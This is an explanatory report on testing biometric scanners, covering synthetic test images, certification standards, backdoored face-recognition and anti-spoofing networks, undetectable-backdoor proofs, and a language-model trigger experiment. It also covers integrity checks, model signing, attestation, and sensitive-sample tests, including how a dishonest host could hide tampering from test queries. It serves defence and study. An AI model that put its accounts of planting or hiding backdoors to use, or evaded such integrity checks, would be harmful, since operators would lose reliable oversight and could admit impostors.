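A fixed test set may stay in use for years, and anyone whose scan is in it can't change their face or iris if the set leaks. Under NIST's guidelines, operators may use login scans only to update templates or, with explicit consent, for research, and must erase them immediately afterwards. Computer-generated faces and irises largely avoid these problems. They also let a tester vary one property at a time, such as lighting, and fill gaps where volunteers are scarce.

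The main risk with synthetic images is that they are too easy to reject. If a generator produces cleaner or more typical iris images than a real camera does, the classifier may give them lower scores than it gives real strangers, and the test will make the scanner look safer than it is. The tester can check for this by running both kinds of image through the approved system and comparing the scores. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images of real strangers score above 0.60, but only 5 of 10,000 synthetic images do. The synthetic images are then 20 times less likely to score near the threshold, so they can't replace real ones when estimating the false accept rate.

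A generator may also produce many nearly identical faces, so 10,000 images could represent far fewer than 10,000 people. Comparing the synthetic faces with one another would reveal this. Synthetic faces don't fully protect privacy, because generators are trained on images of real people and may sometimes reproduce one closely.

Synthetic faces are harder to use as test inputs when the scanner checks for injected media. The laboratory that evaluated Persona's software attacked it with at least 15 types of false media, including AI-generated faces, which the software was supposed to block. A scanner with a similar detector should refuse a synthetic face before it reaches the classifier, so the tester has to submit synthetic images directly to an isolated copy of the classifier or check the reason codes.

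The realism of synthetic iris images matters little when testing for gross faults. A classifier that accepts everyone will also accept an unrealistic synthetic iris, as long as the image passes the earlier checks. Synthetic images are therefore a sensible choice for frequent routine tests, with real volunteers' scans used for near-threshold tests and for measuring error rates.

### What official programmes require

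Two international standards define most of the measurements. The current edition of ISO/IEC 19795-1, from 2021, covers error rates with ordinary impostors, and the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers presentation attacks. That edition added RIAPAR, which, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR*, combines the rate of accepted artefacts with the rate of refused genuine users. A detector that refuses everybody would score perfectly on artefacts, so the combined figure prevents a developer from hiding that failure. NIST, the FIDO Alliance and Android set their own limits on the results.

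A separate technical specification from the European standards committee CEN, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099), covers injection attacks.

| Programme | Ordinary impostors accepted, at most | Artefacts accepted, at most | Injected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 1 in 10,000 comparisons, in every demographic group | 7% (recommended) | operator should verify the sensor, no error limit |
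| FIDO Alliance, BioLevel 1 | 1 in 100 tested, 1 in 10,000 claimed by the developer | 15% | no limit in version 4.1 |
| FIDO Alliance, BioLevel 1+ | 1 in 10,000 tested | 15% | no limit in version 4.1 |
| FIDO Alliance, BioLevel 2 | 1 in 100 tested, 1 in 10,000 claimed by the developer | 7% | no limit in version 4.1 |
| FIDO Alliance, BioLevel 2+ | 1 in 10,000 tested | 7% | no limit in version 4.1 |
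| Android, Class 3 | 1 in 50,000 | 7% | secure path required |
| Android, Class 2 | 1 in 50,000 | 20% | secure path required |
| Android, Class 1 | 1 in 50,000 | 30% | secure path not required |
| CEN | not covered | not covered | tests at three levels: Basic, Substantial and High |

NIST's row comes from the final guidelines of July 2025. They require presentation attack detection for faces, recommend it for irises and fingerprints, and ban voice comparison. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against the guidelines, has published criteria for this edition.

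At the FIDO Alliance's BioLevels 1 and 2, the laboratory tests a limit of only 1 in 100, and the figure of 1 in 10,000 is the developer's own claim. Under the certification policy of the FIDO Alliance (2024), laboratories should treat such claims as checklist items and not analyse them in depth. Another passage in the requirements contradicts the table above by assigning the stricter test to BioLevels 2 and 2+. The table is probably right, because the requirements call for only 25 test subjects at BioLevel 2, who form 300 pairs, far too few to test a rate of 1 in 10,000.

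FIDO Alliance's *Resource Documentation* lists version 4.1 of the requirements, from January 2025, as active. A newer version may exist, since Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* reported in February 2026 that the FIDO Alliance had added requirements for injection attacks to its component programme.

Android's artefact limits in the table apply to all artefact types combined. A Class 3 product may accept up to 40% of attempts with any single type, although Android strongly recommends no more than 7%. A rejection test that used only the type the product accepts most often could therefore measure an acceptance rate several times the combined limit.

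CEN approved its provisional specification in October 2024 for an initial three years. The planned international standard, ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, was still a working draft in mid-2026, and Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* described CEN's document as the only such specification in operation. The CEN specification does not cover the evaluation of cryptographic protections, or injected images that the system refuses for poor quality.

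Published results can look stronger than they are. Biometric Update's *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge* reports that Aware's software blocked all 600 injection attacks in a laboratory test and accepted all 300 genuine transactions. Even if the attempts were independent, a product that lets through 1 attack in 200 would still block all 600 about 5% of the time. Attempts that share a method aren't independent, so the result is weaker evidence about methods the laboratory didn't try.

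### Certificates and the installed system

A certificate describes the product a laboratory examined on a certain date. Under the FIDO Alliance's policy, it names the version, the test environment and the level reached. Certificates for remote face verification expire after three years, but the policy lists no expiry date for biometric component certificates. Certificates for injection attack detection are just as specific. Biometric Update's *Identomat proves IAD capability with High-level certification against CEN/TS 18099* describes one that covers version 13.0 of a single component for Apple phones.

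Developers must report changes, and the amount of new testing depends on the change. The developer can justify a small software change in writing if it doesn't affect matching, as with a new build for another platform. A major change that affects matching requires a new laboratory test, but the laboratory can reuse its stored scans if the developer has never received them. Any software change combined with a new sensor requires a new certification. Like the laboratory, an operator should keep its negative examples private, because a developer who has a copy could train the network to reject those particular images.

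These rules cover changes that the developer knows about and reports. If an intruder alters the model in one scanner, the product keeps its certificate, and the laboratory has no reason to inspect that scanner. Certification applies to particular operating points, so an operator can also leave the certified configuration by accident, for instance by choosing a more lenient threshold.

Evaluations may also leave out parts of the system that an attacker could change. The June 2025 edition of ISO/IEC 19792, a standard for evaluating the security of biometric systems, excludes requirements on databases and communication channels from its scope (ISO, 2025). An evaluator who followed it alone might never examine how the operator protects stored templates.

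A certificate can help a buyer choose a product, and it offers evidence about rare errors that an operator couldn't practically measure. But evidence about an installed scanner has to come from testing that scanner. The operator needs a dated record of the negative examples submitted to it, the software version and threshold in use, and the decision, score and reason code for each example.

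## Tampering that rejection tests do not reveal

An attacker can get one accomplice through a door without making the scanner accept everyone. Suppose an altered scanner treats one outsider, Carla, as the enrolled employee Anna, and decides correctly about everyone else. It passes the positive tests because it still admits Anna and her colleagues, and the negative tests because it still refuses other strangers and colleagues who claim the wrong name. A change like this, which alters decisions only for people or inputs the attacker has chosen, is called a backdoor.

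Random testing has almost no chance of finding Carla. Suppose a tester recruits strangers at random from a city of one million people and has each claim one of 1,000 enrolled names at random. Only Carla claiming Anna's name would reveal the change, so the chance per attempt is one in a billion. The tester would need about three billion attempts for a 95% chance of success, by the detection formula. An unaltered scanner with a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000 would wrongly accept about 300,000 of those attempts, so the tester could not recognize one more as a sign of tampering. Comparing each stranger with every template removes the need to guess the name, but the tester still has to recruit Carla. With 300 strangers, the chance of that is 0.03%.

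### Models that err only on chosen people

Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, showed that such a change is possible in a real face recognition network. They altered FaceNet, which supplied the face features in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, so that it made mistakes about people they had selected in advance. Ordinary photographs of those people were enough to trigger the mistakes, whereas most earlier backdoors worked only if the attacker wore a special object or edited the image.

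The researchers produced two effects. The first stops the network from matching two photographs of the same person, which could hide that person from a camera system that searches for wanted people. The second makes the network match photographs of two different people, so that either could pass as the other. The table gives averages over 100 alterations with randomly chosen targets. LFW is a public collection of face photographs, and SLLFW is a harder version in which the non-matching pairs look alike.

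| Network trained on | Tested on | Accuracy before | Accuracy after hiding one person | Hidden person's photographs not matched | Accuracy after merging two people | Merged people matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | LFW | 99.35% | 99.32% | 97.41% | 99.30% | 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace | LFW | 98.30% | 98.33% | 97.67% | 98.33% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2 | SLLFW | 94.85% | 94.69% | 99.48% | 94.66% | 77.48% |
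| CASIA-WebFace | SLLFW | 92.75% | 92.68% | 99.53% | 92.74% | 67.52% |

The accuracy columns exclude the targets. On a test of 6,000 pairs, the fall from 99.35% to 99.30% is three extra mistakes. Accuracy rose slightly in two of the eight cases.

Merging worked less well on SLLFW because telling similar people apart requires a stricter threshold. An operator could therefore limit the damage by using look-alike pairs to set the threshold. But an impostor's 77% chance of a match is still high, and repeated attempts could raise it.

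Look-alikes are less useful as test impostors here, because the attacker can choose two people who look nothing alike. An altered network matched photographs of Morgan Freeman to photographs of Scarlett Johansson 98.47% of the time. One network can also contain several backdoors, even from attackers who don't know about each other. After the researchers added backdoors for ten celebrities to the same network, it failed to match each celebrity's photographs to one another at least 96% of the time, and its accuracy on other people was still 98.87%.

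A test that includes the chosen people would reveal either effect. If the hidden person is enrolled, a positive test with that person will nearly always fail. If both merged people are enrolled, the tester can find them by submitting every enrolled person's scan under everyone else's name. Testing is difficult when a chosen person is an outsider like Carla, because even a tester who suspected a backdoor wouldn't know whose photograph to submit.

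Comparing scores with those recorded from the original network may reveal this tampering. Zehavi and colleagues' analysis implies that hiding one person also slightly increases the distances between other faces. With FaceNet's 512 features, the squared distance between two unrelated faces grows by about 0.2% on average. That would change few decisions, but it is much larger than ordinary rounding differences, so a tester with precise original scores should notice it.

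Comparing a network's scores with a earlier record reveals tampering only if the record predates the tampering. The researchers consider an attacker who downloads a public network, alters it and republishes it as an improved version. A buyer who installs that version and then records its scores will treat the altered scores as correct. The researchers found that their alteration left a mathematical trace in the network's weights, but they then produced a version without it.

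### Poisoned presentation attack detectors

The networks that detect photographs and masks can contain backdoors too. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025), Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki tampered with the training data of two such detectors, STDN and PatchNet. They aimed to make a detector accept one chosen artefact, an image of a face on a screen, but still reject others.

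They used two public collections of videos showing live faces, printed photographs and screens. SiW has 4,778 videos of 165 people, and OULU-NPU has 4,950 videos of 55 people. They compared their own poisoning method with an earlier one. The overall error in the table is the average of the share of artefacts accepted (for the worst type) and the share of live faces refused.

| Collection | Detector | Poisoning method | Live training images replaced | Overall error before | Overall error after | Chosen artefact accepted |
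|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiW | STDN | new | 50% | 12.68% | 19.06% | 100% |
| SiW | STDN | earlier | 50% | 13.66% | 11.56% | 92.31% |
| SiW | PatchNet | new | 60% | 2.56% | 1.98% | 100% |
| SiW | PatchNet | earlier | 50% | 1.90% | 2.04% | 93.89% |
| OULU-NPU | PatchNet | earlier | 60% | 3.54% | 8.90% | 40.00% |
| OULU-NPU | PatchNet | new | 80% | 8.37% | 8.00% | 43.33% |

The most worrying result for a tester is in the third row, where the poisoned detector made fewer mistakes overall than the clean one but accepted the chosen artefact every time. A test with hundreds of other photographs and screens would have made it look better than the clean detector.

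The attack has serious limits, though. It required replacing at least half of the live training images, which would be hard for anyone who didn't control the training. In the test where PatchNet accepted the chosen artefact every time, the researchers couldn't get STDN to accept it without making STDN noticeably worse overall. They describe STDN's overall error as almost unchanged in the case shown in the first row, but by their own figures it rose by half. An operator who compared the detector with an earlier version would probably notice the increase.

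Fooling this detector doesn't open the door by itself, because the artefact still has to match an enrolled person's template.

### Backdoors in complete systems

A backdoor that works in one network of a face recognition system may fail once the system's other stages have processed the image. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, measured how often this happens. They built 20 complete systems from two face detectors, two presentation attack detectors and five feature extractors. They then tried 15 attack scenarios, nearly all of which involved tampering with a single network.

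In the main scenario, an accomplice enrols while displaying a particular pattern, the trigger. Anyone who later displays the same pattern can match the accomplice's template. For each attack, the researchers calculated a survival rate:

survival rate = share of faces detected × share accepted as live × share of pairs wrongly matched.

Each share is calculated only from the images that passed the previous stage. If a presentation attack detector accepts only 20% of the images with a trigger, the survival rate can't exceed 20%, even if the feature extractor matches every image it receives.

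The researchers found successful backdoors in every type of network. In one of the 20 systems, a backdoor in the presentation attack detector had a survival rate of up to 82.5%, and one in the feature extractor up to 71.3%. Tampering with the face detector so that it misplaced the eyes and mouth led to survival rates of up to 93.4%, even though the later networks were untouched. Those networks had probably never been trained on such badly aligned faces, and so confused them with one another, much as Deng and colleagues' network did with unrecognisable faces.

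Other attacks failed. One trigger fooled the presentation attack detector every time in isolation but didn't work in the complete system, probably because the software that straightens each face damaged the pattern. With some triggers for the feature extractor, an untampered presentation attack detector stopped about 80% of the images. The researchers also tried to make a face with a trigger match many ordinary users, which would remove the need for an accomplice. This succeeded at most 15.2% of the time, even when they tested the feature extractor alone.

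The researchers digitally added the triggers to stored photographs, so these rates may not apply to patterns that people wear in front of a camera. Even so, the results show that an operator can't assume the other stages will stop a backdoor.

An ordinary rejection test would miss these backdoors because none of the strangers displays the trigger. The attack is easier to stop at enrolment, where an accomplice must display the pattern. Staff who supervise enrolment can refuse to register anyone with an unusual mask, sticker or pair of glasses, though they might miss a subtle pattern. Supervision is worthwhile even if nobody has tampered with the networks, because in one scenario Le Roux and colleagues used a specially designed mask pattern with clean networks, and it survived about as often as some of the backdoors.

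### Searching images for triggers

Another defence is to look for the trigger in each image. Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Correction*, checked each of 300 images for suspicious marks, make-up or objects using five commercial AI models that can describe pictures. An image counted as poisoned if at least three of the five models flagged it. The images came from two face collections, PubFig and LFW, and from CIFAR-10, which has no faces.

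| Collection | Poisoned images | Flagged | Clean images | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 10 | 10 (100%) | 90 | 5 (5.6%) |
| LFW | 17 | 17 (100%) | 83 | 1 (1.2%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10 (100%) | 90 | 2 (2.2%) |

The test used only 37 poisoned images, so a method that misses nearly 8% of poisoned images would still get a perfect score about 5% of the time. The individual models were also much less reliable than the vote. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, missed all ten poisoned CIFAR-10 images and wrongly flagged 48% of the clean PubFig images.

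Wahida and colleagues then tried to neutralise the triggers. Their software adjusted each flagged image slightly until a classifier trained only on clean images gave the correct label, and it succeeded with every poisoned image. But the software must be given the correct label in advance, and a scanner at a door doesn't have it because its purpose is to identify the person. An operator who already had a classifier trained only on clean images could also use that classifier instead.

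Searching for triggers can't reveal the alterations that Zehavi and colleagues made, because the chosen people look just as they normally do.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

No test that only submits inputs can find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this under a standard cryptographic assumption in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it change any application very slightly so that the classifier gives whatever decision the company wants. On all other applications, the classifier behaves like one without a backdoor.

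The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone can check. Software updates and secure websites depend on such signatures. In the researchers' construction, an efficient method of finding inputs on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original would also forge signatures, breaking the signature scheme.

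The tester in this theorem can submit any inputs they like, choose each one based on earlier answers, and compare the results with those of the original classifier. They still can't find a difference in any practical amount of time. Even if someone shows them inputs that activate the backdoor, they can't produce a new one. Recording scores would not help, because the scores would be identical for every input the tester could find.

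More testing doesn't solve the problem. If one input in 2¹²⁸ activates the backdoor, a tester who had submitted a billion random inputs every second since the Big Bang would have had about a one in a trillion chance of finding one.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a malicious trainer can create an undetectable backdoor, but it does not rule out detecting others. The signature-based backdoor can be added to any classifier, but it is guaranteed to be undetectable only to testers who see just the classifier's answers. Someone who inspects the network itself might notice the part that checks signatures.

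Goldwasser and colleagues proved a narrower result for testers who can read all the weights and training data. It depends on different cryptographic assumptions and covers two simple methods, Random Fourier Features and one that trains a network with a single hidden layer. In both, the trainer uses the prescribed method and data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. The researchers leave open whether the same is possible for other popular training methods. Modern face recognition networks have many layers, so the result doesn't apply to them directly.

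A biometric scanner also makes such a backdoor harder to use, because noise in the camera changes every image a little and would probably destroy the tiny, exact change that activates the backdoor. The attacker might therefore have to inject the image digitally, which a check on the data's origin should prevent. Zehavi and colleagues' backdoors don't have this weakness, because they respond to a person's face in any ordinary photograph.

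Many backdoors in published experiments come from poisoned training data, as in Iwamatsu and colleagues' work. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that these backdoors probably don't meet their strict definition of undetectable, because researchers have found statistical traces of poisoning inside trained networks. An operator with a few hundred test images might still miss such a backdoor.

In the October 2026 preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko proves a related limit on attackers whose backdoors enter a network only through the labels of poisoned training examples. To install such a backdoor, the attacker's training procedure has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with the same number of correctly labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the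 attacker can't install the backdoor either.

In experiments with four language models, the attacker could install a secret rule and the defender could reconstruct it when the rule was easy to learn, but both did no better than chance when learning the rule was as hard as solving a standard cryptographic problem.

Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, and doesn't help a defender detect a backdoor. The defender needs full access to the network and a supply of known triggers, and an operator might have those triggers only after catching several intruders. The result also doesn't cover direct changes to a finished network's weights, such as those Zehavi and colleagues made.

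### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. One way to try is to train the suspect classifier a little further, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive this.

They also analysed adding random noise to every input, which can wipe out a slight change made by an attacker. To choose the amount, the defender must know how large that change might be. Too much noise makes the classifier useless for everyone, and an attacker who knows the amount can prepare a backdoor that withstands it. Noise would do little against a backdoor that responds to a particular person, because all images close to that person's photograph would produce the same wrong answer.

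In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare their proposed method to washing hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them and does no harm if there are none. The idea for the method comes from older work on correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers from 0 to 99 and starts again at 0 after 99, so that 77 + 73 gives 50. Somebody has planted a wrong answer for 20 + 30. The user picks a random number, say 57, and has the program compute 20 + 57 and 30 − 57. The answers are 77 and 73, and the program adds them to get 50, the correct answer to 20 + 30. The planted answer had no effect because the program was never given 20 + 30. If the program also makes occasional random mistakes, the user can repeat the process with other random numbers and take the most common answer.

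The method works because the answer to any addition can be worked out from the answers to random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods can remove backdoors from classifiers and other models when the correct answers are closely approximated by a linear formula, a polynomial or certain simple yes-or-no rules, such as short decision trees. These conditions apply to the task, so they can hold even if an attacker built the model. The defender doesn't need to see the model's weights.

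Recognising a face or an iris doesn't obviously meet any of these conditions. Nobody would expect to learn whether a scan shows Anna by combining a classifier's answers about random scans of other people. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real systems. Until then, an operator who suspects a backdoor in a scanner would do better to replace the model with a copy from a trusted source than try to clean it.

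## Checking that the model and its settings are unchanged

A scanner altered to admit Carla as Anna may pass every rejection test, but its model file differs from the approved one. An operator with a reliable record of the approved file can detect the difference without knowing about Carla. This comparison, called an integrity check, needs no test images and can cover the settings, code and stored data as well as the model.

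### Hashes

The simplest way to make the comparison is with a cryptographic hash function, which computes a short number, the hash, from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing one bit of one weight changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. Simpler checksums such as CRC-32 catch accidental damage, but an attacker can easily alter a file while keeping its checksum the same.

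When the operator approves the model, they record its hash. Before loading the model, the scanner hashes the stored file and refuses to load it if the hash differs from the recorded one. This would stop Kissner's intruder, who can alter the model file but not the scanner's code, unless the intruder can also replace the recorded hash.

### Signatures

A digital signature protects the recorded hash. The developer signs the hash with a private key and gives every scanner the matching public key, which can only check signatures. An intruder who replaced both the model and its hash would still lack a valid signature for the new hash.

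A model usually consists of several files. According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), signing each file separately complicates verification and can leave the files inconsistent with one another. The coalition recommends signing a single manifest, which lists the hash of every file. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a format for such manifests, in which one signature can cover the weights, configuration files and datasets together (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, 2025). The signature is kept in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model.

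To verify a model, the scanner does the following:

1. It checks that the signer is someone the operator has decided to trust.
2. It checks the signature on the manifest with that signer's public key.
3. It computes the hash of each file on disk.
4. It compares each result with the manifest and rejects the model if any file doesn't match.

The first step matters because anybody can create a pair of keys and correctly sign a malicious model. The scanner should also reject files that the manifest doesn't list, since an extra settings file might override the approved threshold.

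An old model with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so an intruder could reinstall it. To prevent this, the scanner needs a current list of approved versions as well as the public key. Attackers who steal a private key can sign anything. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a newer practice that reduces this risk by using signing certificates that expire soon after they are issued.

### What the check has to cover

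Hashing only the weights would leave an intruder many other ways to change the scanner's decisions.

| Component | Example of an alteration | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | another model replaces the approved one | anything from one wrong match to accepting everyone |
| Threshold | 0.80 becomes 0.50 | more impostors get in |
| Preprocessing | software divides pixel values by 255 twice | the classifier receives almost black images |
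| Input-type check | someone switches off the iris detector | images without an iris reach the classifier |
| Templates | Carla's template replaces Anna's | Carla gets in under Anna's name |
| Code | the program ignores the score | the scanner accepts everyone |

The developer can sign most of these before delivery. The threshold may differ between sites, so whoever approves a change to it has to sign the new settings.

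Templates are harder to protect because the database changes whenever somebody enrols. The enrolment server can sign each new template, but the signature must also cover the person's name. Otherwise an intruder could move Carla's correctly signed template into Anna's record. A former employee's record restored from a backup would still pass the check, because its old signature is still valid. The server can prevent this by signing a list of all current records.

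### From the file to memory

A signature check guarantees only that nobody changed the files between signing and verification. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends signing a model as soon as possible after training and verifying it just before loading it into memory. An insider could alter the model before publication, and a scanner that verified its model only on installation would miss any later change to the file. Ideally, the scanner hashes the same bytes that it loads, so that nobody can swap the file between verification and loading.

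The program that checks the signature also needs protection, because an intruder who can alter it can make it approve anything. Remote attestation addresses this by having a security chip in the scanner send a separate server a record of the software the scanner started.

When the scanner starts, a small program that nobody can rewrite hashes the next program and sends the result to the chip before running it. That program does the same for the one after it, and so on until the recognition software has hashed the model and its settings. The chip combines each new hash, h, with the value, R, that it already holds:

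R_new = H(R_old ‖ h),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two numbers end to end. Changing any component, or the order in which they load, changes the final value. Software can add to this value but can't reset it without restarting the scanner.

The server then sends the scanner a random number. The chip signs this number and R with a private key that never leaves the chip, and the scanner returns the signature with a list of the individual hashes. The server checks the signature, recalculates R from the list, and compares each hash with the approved one. As with signed images, the random number stops an intruder from resending an old report.

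Le Merrer and Trédan point out in *TamperNN* (2019) that remote attestation works only if both sides have installed a system for it. Such systems may stop measuring once the operating system has started, in which case the attestation report doesn't cover the model. A buyer should ask the developer which components the report includes.

Neither a file hash nor a startup attestation detects changes made to the weights in memory after loading. The scanner uses the altered weights for every decision until it restarts, even though the file on disk still matches its hash. Software can hash the weights in memory at intervals, but if loading converts them to another format, this check needs a separate reference value. Restarting the scanner from verified files removes the altered weights but doesn't fix the weakness that allowed the change.

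### Official guidance and standards

Model signing has only recently become common. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced the first full version of OpenSSF's free signing software in April 2025 (*Launch of Model Signing v1.0*), and the format followed in June. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its own catalogue since March 2025.

Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) recommends that organisations check models with hashes or signatures, keep a registry of versions they have verified, tested and approved, and test a model's behaviour at the start and periodically afterwards. The directorate issued the guidance jointly with agencies in Britain, the United States and five other countries. Its *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), which summarises the guidance's March 2026 revision, lists performance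 testing among the main additions.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a formal European standard. According to the trade publication AI News, it requires developers to supply hashes for model components, and operators to have a recovery plan that can restore a "known good state". Keeping an approved copy of the model where an intruder can't reach it would help operators meet the second requirement.

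In the United States, NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, including controls for model weights and configuration settings. Its outline for predictive AI (NIST, 2026) is still a draft.

These documents mostly concern stored files. A signature on a file doesn't prove that the file produced a particular decision, because the scanner may have run something else. Sharif suggests a chain of signed records from the training data to each output, in an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that is not an official standard.

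### A matching hash and a bad model

A matching hash shows that a file is the approved one, but the approved model may itself be faulty. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that verification detects only changes made after publication. If the developer's model accepted everyone or contained a backdoor from the start, its signature would still be valid and every scanner would load it.

A developer can add test results to the signed manifest, such as a false accept rate at a stated threshold. The signature then proves who reported the results and that nobody has changed them since, but the results could still be false.

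### When the owner can't inspect the model

Some organisations run their recognition model on another company's servers, where they can submit images and see the answers but can't read the model's files. They could ask the host for the model's hash, but a dishonest host could send the hash of the original while running something else. An attestation signed by a chip is harder to fake because the host doesn't hold the key, but the organisation must then trust the chip's manufacturer.

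*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) proposes a check that uses only the model's outputs. Before handing over the model, the owner prepares a few images, called sensitive samples, and records the original model's output for each. Later, the owner submits the same images to the hosted model and compares its outputs with the recorded ones.

Ordinary images are poor at revealing small changes to a model's weights because such changes rarely alter the labels the model gives them. The researchers therefore looked for images whose outputs depend strongly on the weights. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight, w. If w changes from 0.50 to 0.51, the output changes by 0.01 for an input of 1 and by 0.10 for an input of 10.

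In a real network, let f(W, x) be the outputs for image x with weights W. If somebody changes the weights by a small amount Δw, output number i changes by approximately

(∂f_i/∂W) · Δw,

where ∂f_i/∂W is the gradient, a list that shows how strongly the output responds to each weight. The owner doesn't know Δw in advance, but a longer gradient means a larger change in output on average. VerIDeep therefore searches for the image v that maximises the total squared length of the gradients for all outputs:

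v = argmax_x Σ_i ‖∂f_i/∂W‖².

The search has two constraints. Every pixel must stay within the valid range, such as 0 to 255, so that the image passes ordinary format checks. The image must also stay close to a real one, v₀, so that the host can't easily recognise it as a test:

‖x − v₀‖ ≤ ε.

Starting from v₀, the software repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that increases sensitivity. It stops when the image has moved too far from v₀ or after a set number of steps. In the experiments, it calculated sensitivity only for the weights in the last layer, because all the known attacks the researchers considered changed that layer.

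One image may not be enough to detect a change, because if a unit in the network outputs zero for that image, small changes to the weights that carry its output forward don't affect the answer. The researchers therefore chose images that activated different units. Their software repeatedly picked the candidate image that activated the most units not yet covered. In a face recognition network, ten images together activated 3,296 of 4,096 units.

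### How well sensitive samples worked

He and colleagues tested four kinds of alteration. The table shows the probability, rounded to two decimal places, that the answer changed for at least one sample, depending on how much of the output the host returned.

| Alteration | Samples | Top label only | Top three labels | Probabilities of all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face network | 1 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% |
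| | 2 | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop signs misread as any other sign | 1 | 87.68% | 100% | 88.76% |
| | 2 | 99.97% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop signs misread as a speed limit | 1 | 97.90% | 100% | 100% |
| | 2 | 99.97% | 100% | 100% |
| Weights compressed from 32 bits to 8 | 1 | 50.29% | 100% | 71.21% |
| | 3 | 95.23% | 100% | 99.25% |
| | 5 | 99.14% | 100% | 99.99% |
| | 10 | 99.96% | 100% | 100% |

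Ordinary images did much worse. Two of them revealed the first stop-sign alteration only 10.6% of the time. In a separate test on a small face recognition network, sensitive samples detected more than 95% of cases in which the researchers had changed 1% of the weights at random.

A door scanner that reports only "accept" or "refuse" gives even less information than a top label chosen from many classes, so these rates may not apply to it. A tester who can read the match score would be more likely to notice a small change.

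Each approved update requires new samples, because the check can't distinguish an update from tampering. It also doesn't cover tampering with the program that runs the model. He et al. report no false alarms, since an unchanged network gives the same answers each time. But if tiny changes in the weights strongly affect the model's output for an image, harmless rounding differences may affect it too, so the owner should test the samples on the same type of hardware that the host uses.

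### Markers and the number of queries

Le Merrer and Trédan worked on the same problem but assumed that the model returns only its top label. They call their test images markers and judge a set of markers by the number of queries it requires, s, and by its sensitivity, the probability that at least one marker receives a different label after tampering. If each marker independently changes label with probability p, the sensitivity is 1 − (1 − p)ˢ, the same detection formula as for negative examples. For a 99% chance of detection, the owner needs 7 markers if p is 0.5 but 459 if p is 0.01.

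The researchers compared ordinary test images with three kinds of marker:

- random patterns of black and white pixels, which don't require any knowledge of the model
- test images whose labels changed when the researchers shifted every weight slightly at random
- test images adjusted just enough to receive a different label, so that they lie close to the boundary between two classes

The researchers first tested three small networks that read handwritten digits, using 100 markers of each kind. They altered the networks by compressing the weights, setting small weights to zero, retraining on a few new images, or embedding a hidden ownership mark. Fewer than 2% of the ordinary images changed label after any alteration, and after some alterations none did. Images near a boundary changed label most often on average. In one network, 79% of them changed label after the researchers set small weights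 to zero, and 86% after they added the ownership mark.

In a separate test with a backdoor, about 45% of the random patterns changed label, compared with about 5% of ordinary images. By the formula, testing ten random patterns would detect the backdoor more than 99% of the time, compared with about 42% for ten ordinary images.

Very small alterations went undetected. In one test, the altered network made two more mistakes than the original on 10,000 digits, but none of the markers changed label. A still smaller alteration left the network's accuracy unchanged. On five large image networks, tested with photographs of faces, markers chosen by shifting the weights changed label up to 15 times as often as ordinary images, but neither set detected the smallest alteration.

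### Later methods and dishonest hosts

Researchers have since developed several kinds of test image that are more sensitive. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, compared five methods, including VerIDeep's, on 270 altered networks. Ordinary images changed label 7.1% of the time, compared with 13.0% for VerIDeep's samples and 49.4% for those of the best later method. VerIDeep's advantage over ordinary images was much smaller than the original experiments suggested, perhaps because the newer study used larger networks and a wider range of alterations.

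Hoque and colleagues also found that a dishonest host who knows which method the owner uses can recognise nearly all of the test images and hide the tampering when responding to them. With such a host, the owner would need 221 ordinary images for a 95% chance of seeing ten changed labels, but at least 2,589 test images made with any of the five methods. Making the test images harder to recognise also made them less sensitive to tampering. The test images kept their advantage over ordinary ones in a few cases where the host was prepared for a different method.

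This matters less if an intruder can change only the scanner's model file, because to hide the tampering from particular queries they would have to control the program that answers them.

*Michscan* (2025) notes that some query checks need the model's owner to create the test images, because creating them requires full access to the original weights. A company that buys a scanner without that access would have to ask the vendor for the images. Michscan avoids this requirement by looking for signs of tampering in the device's power consumption while the model runs.

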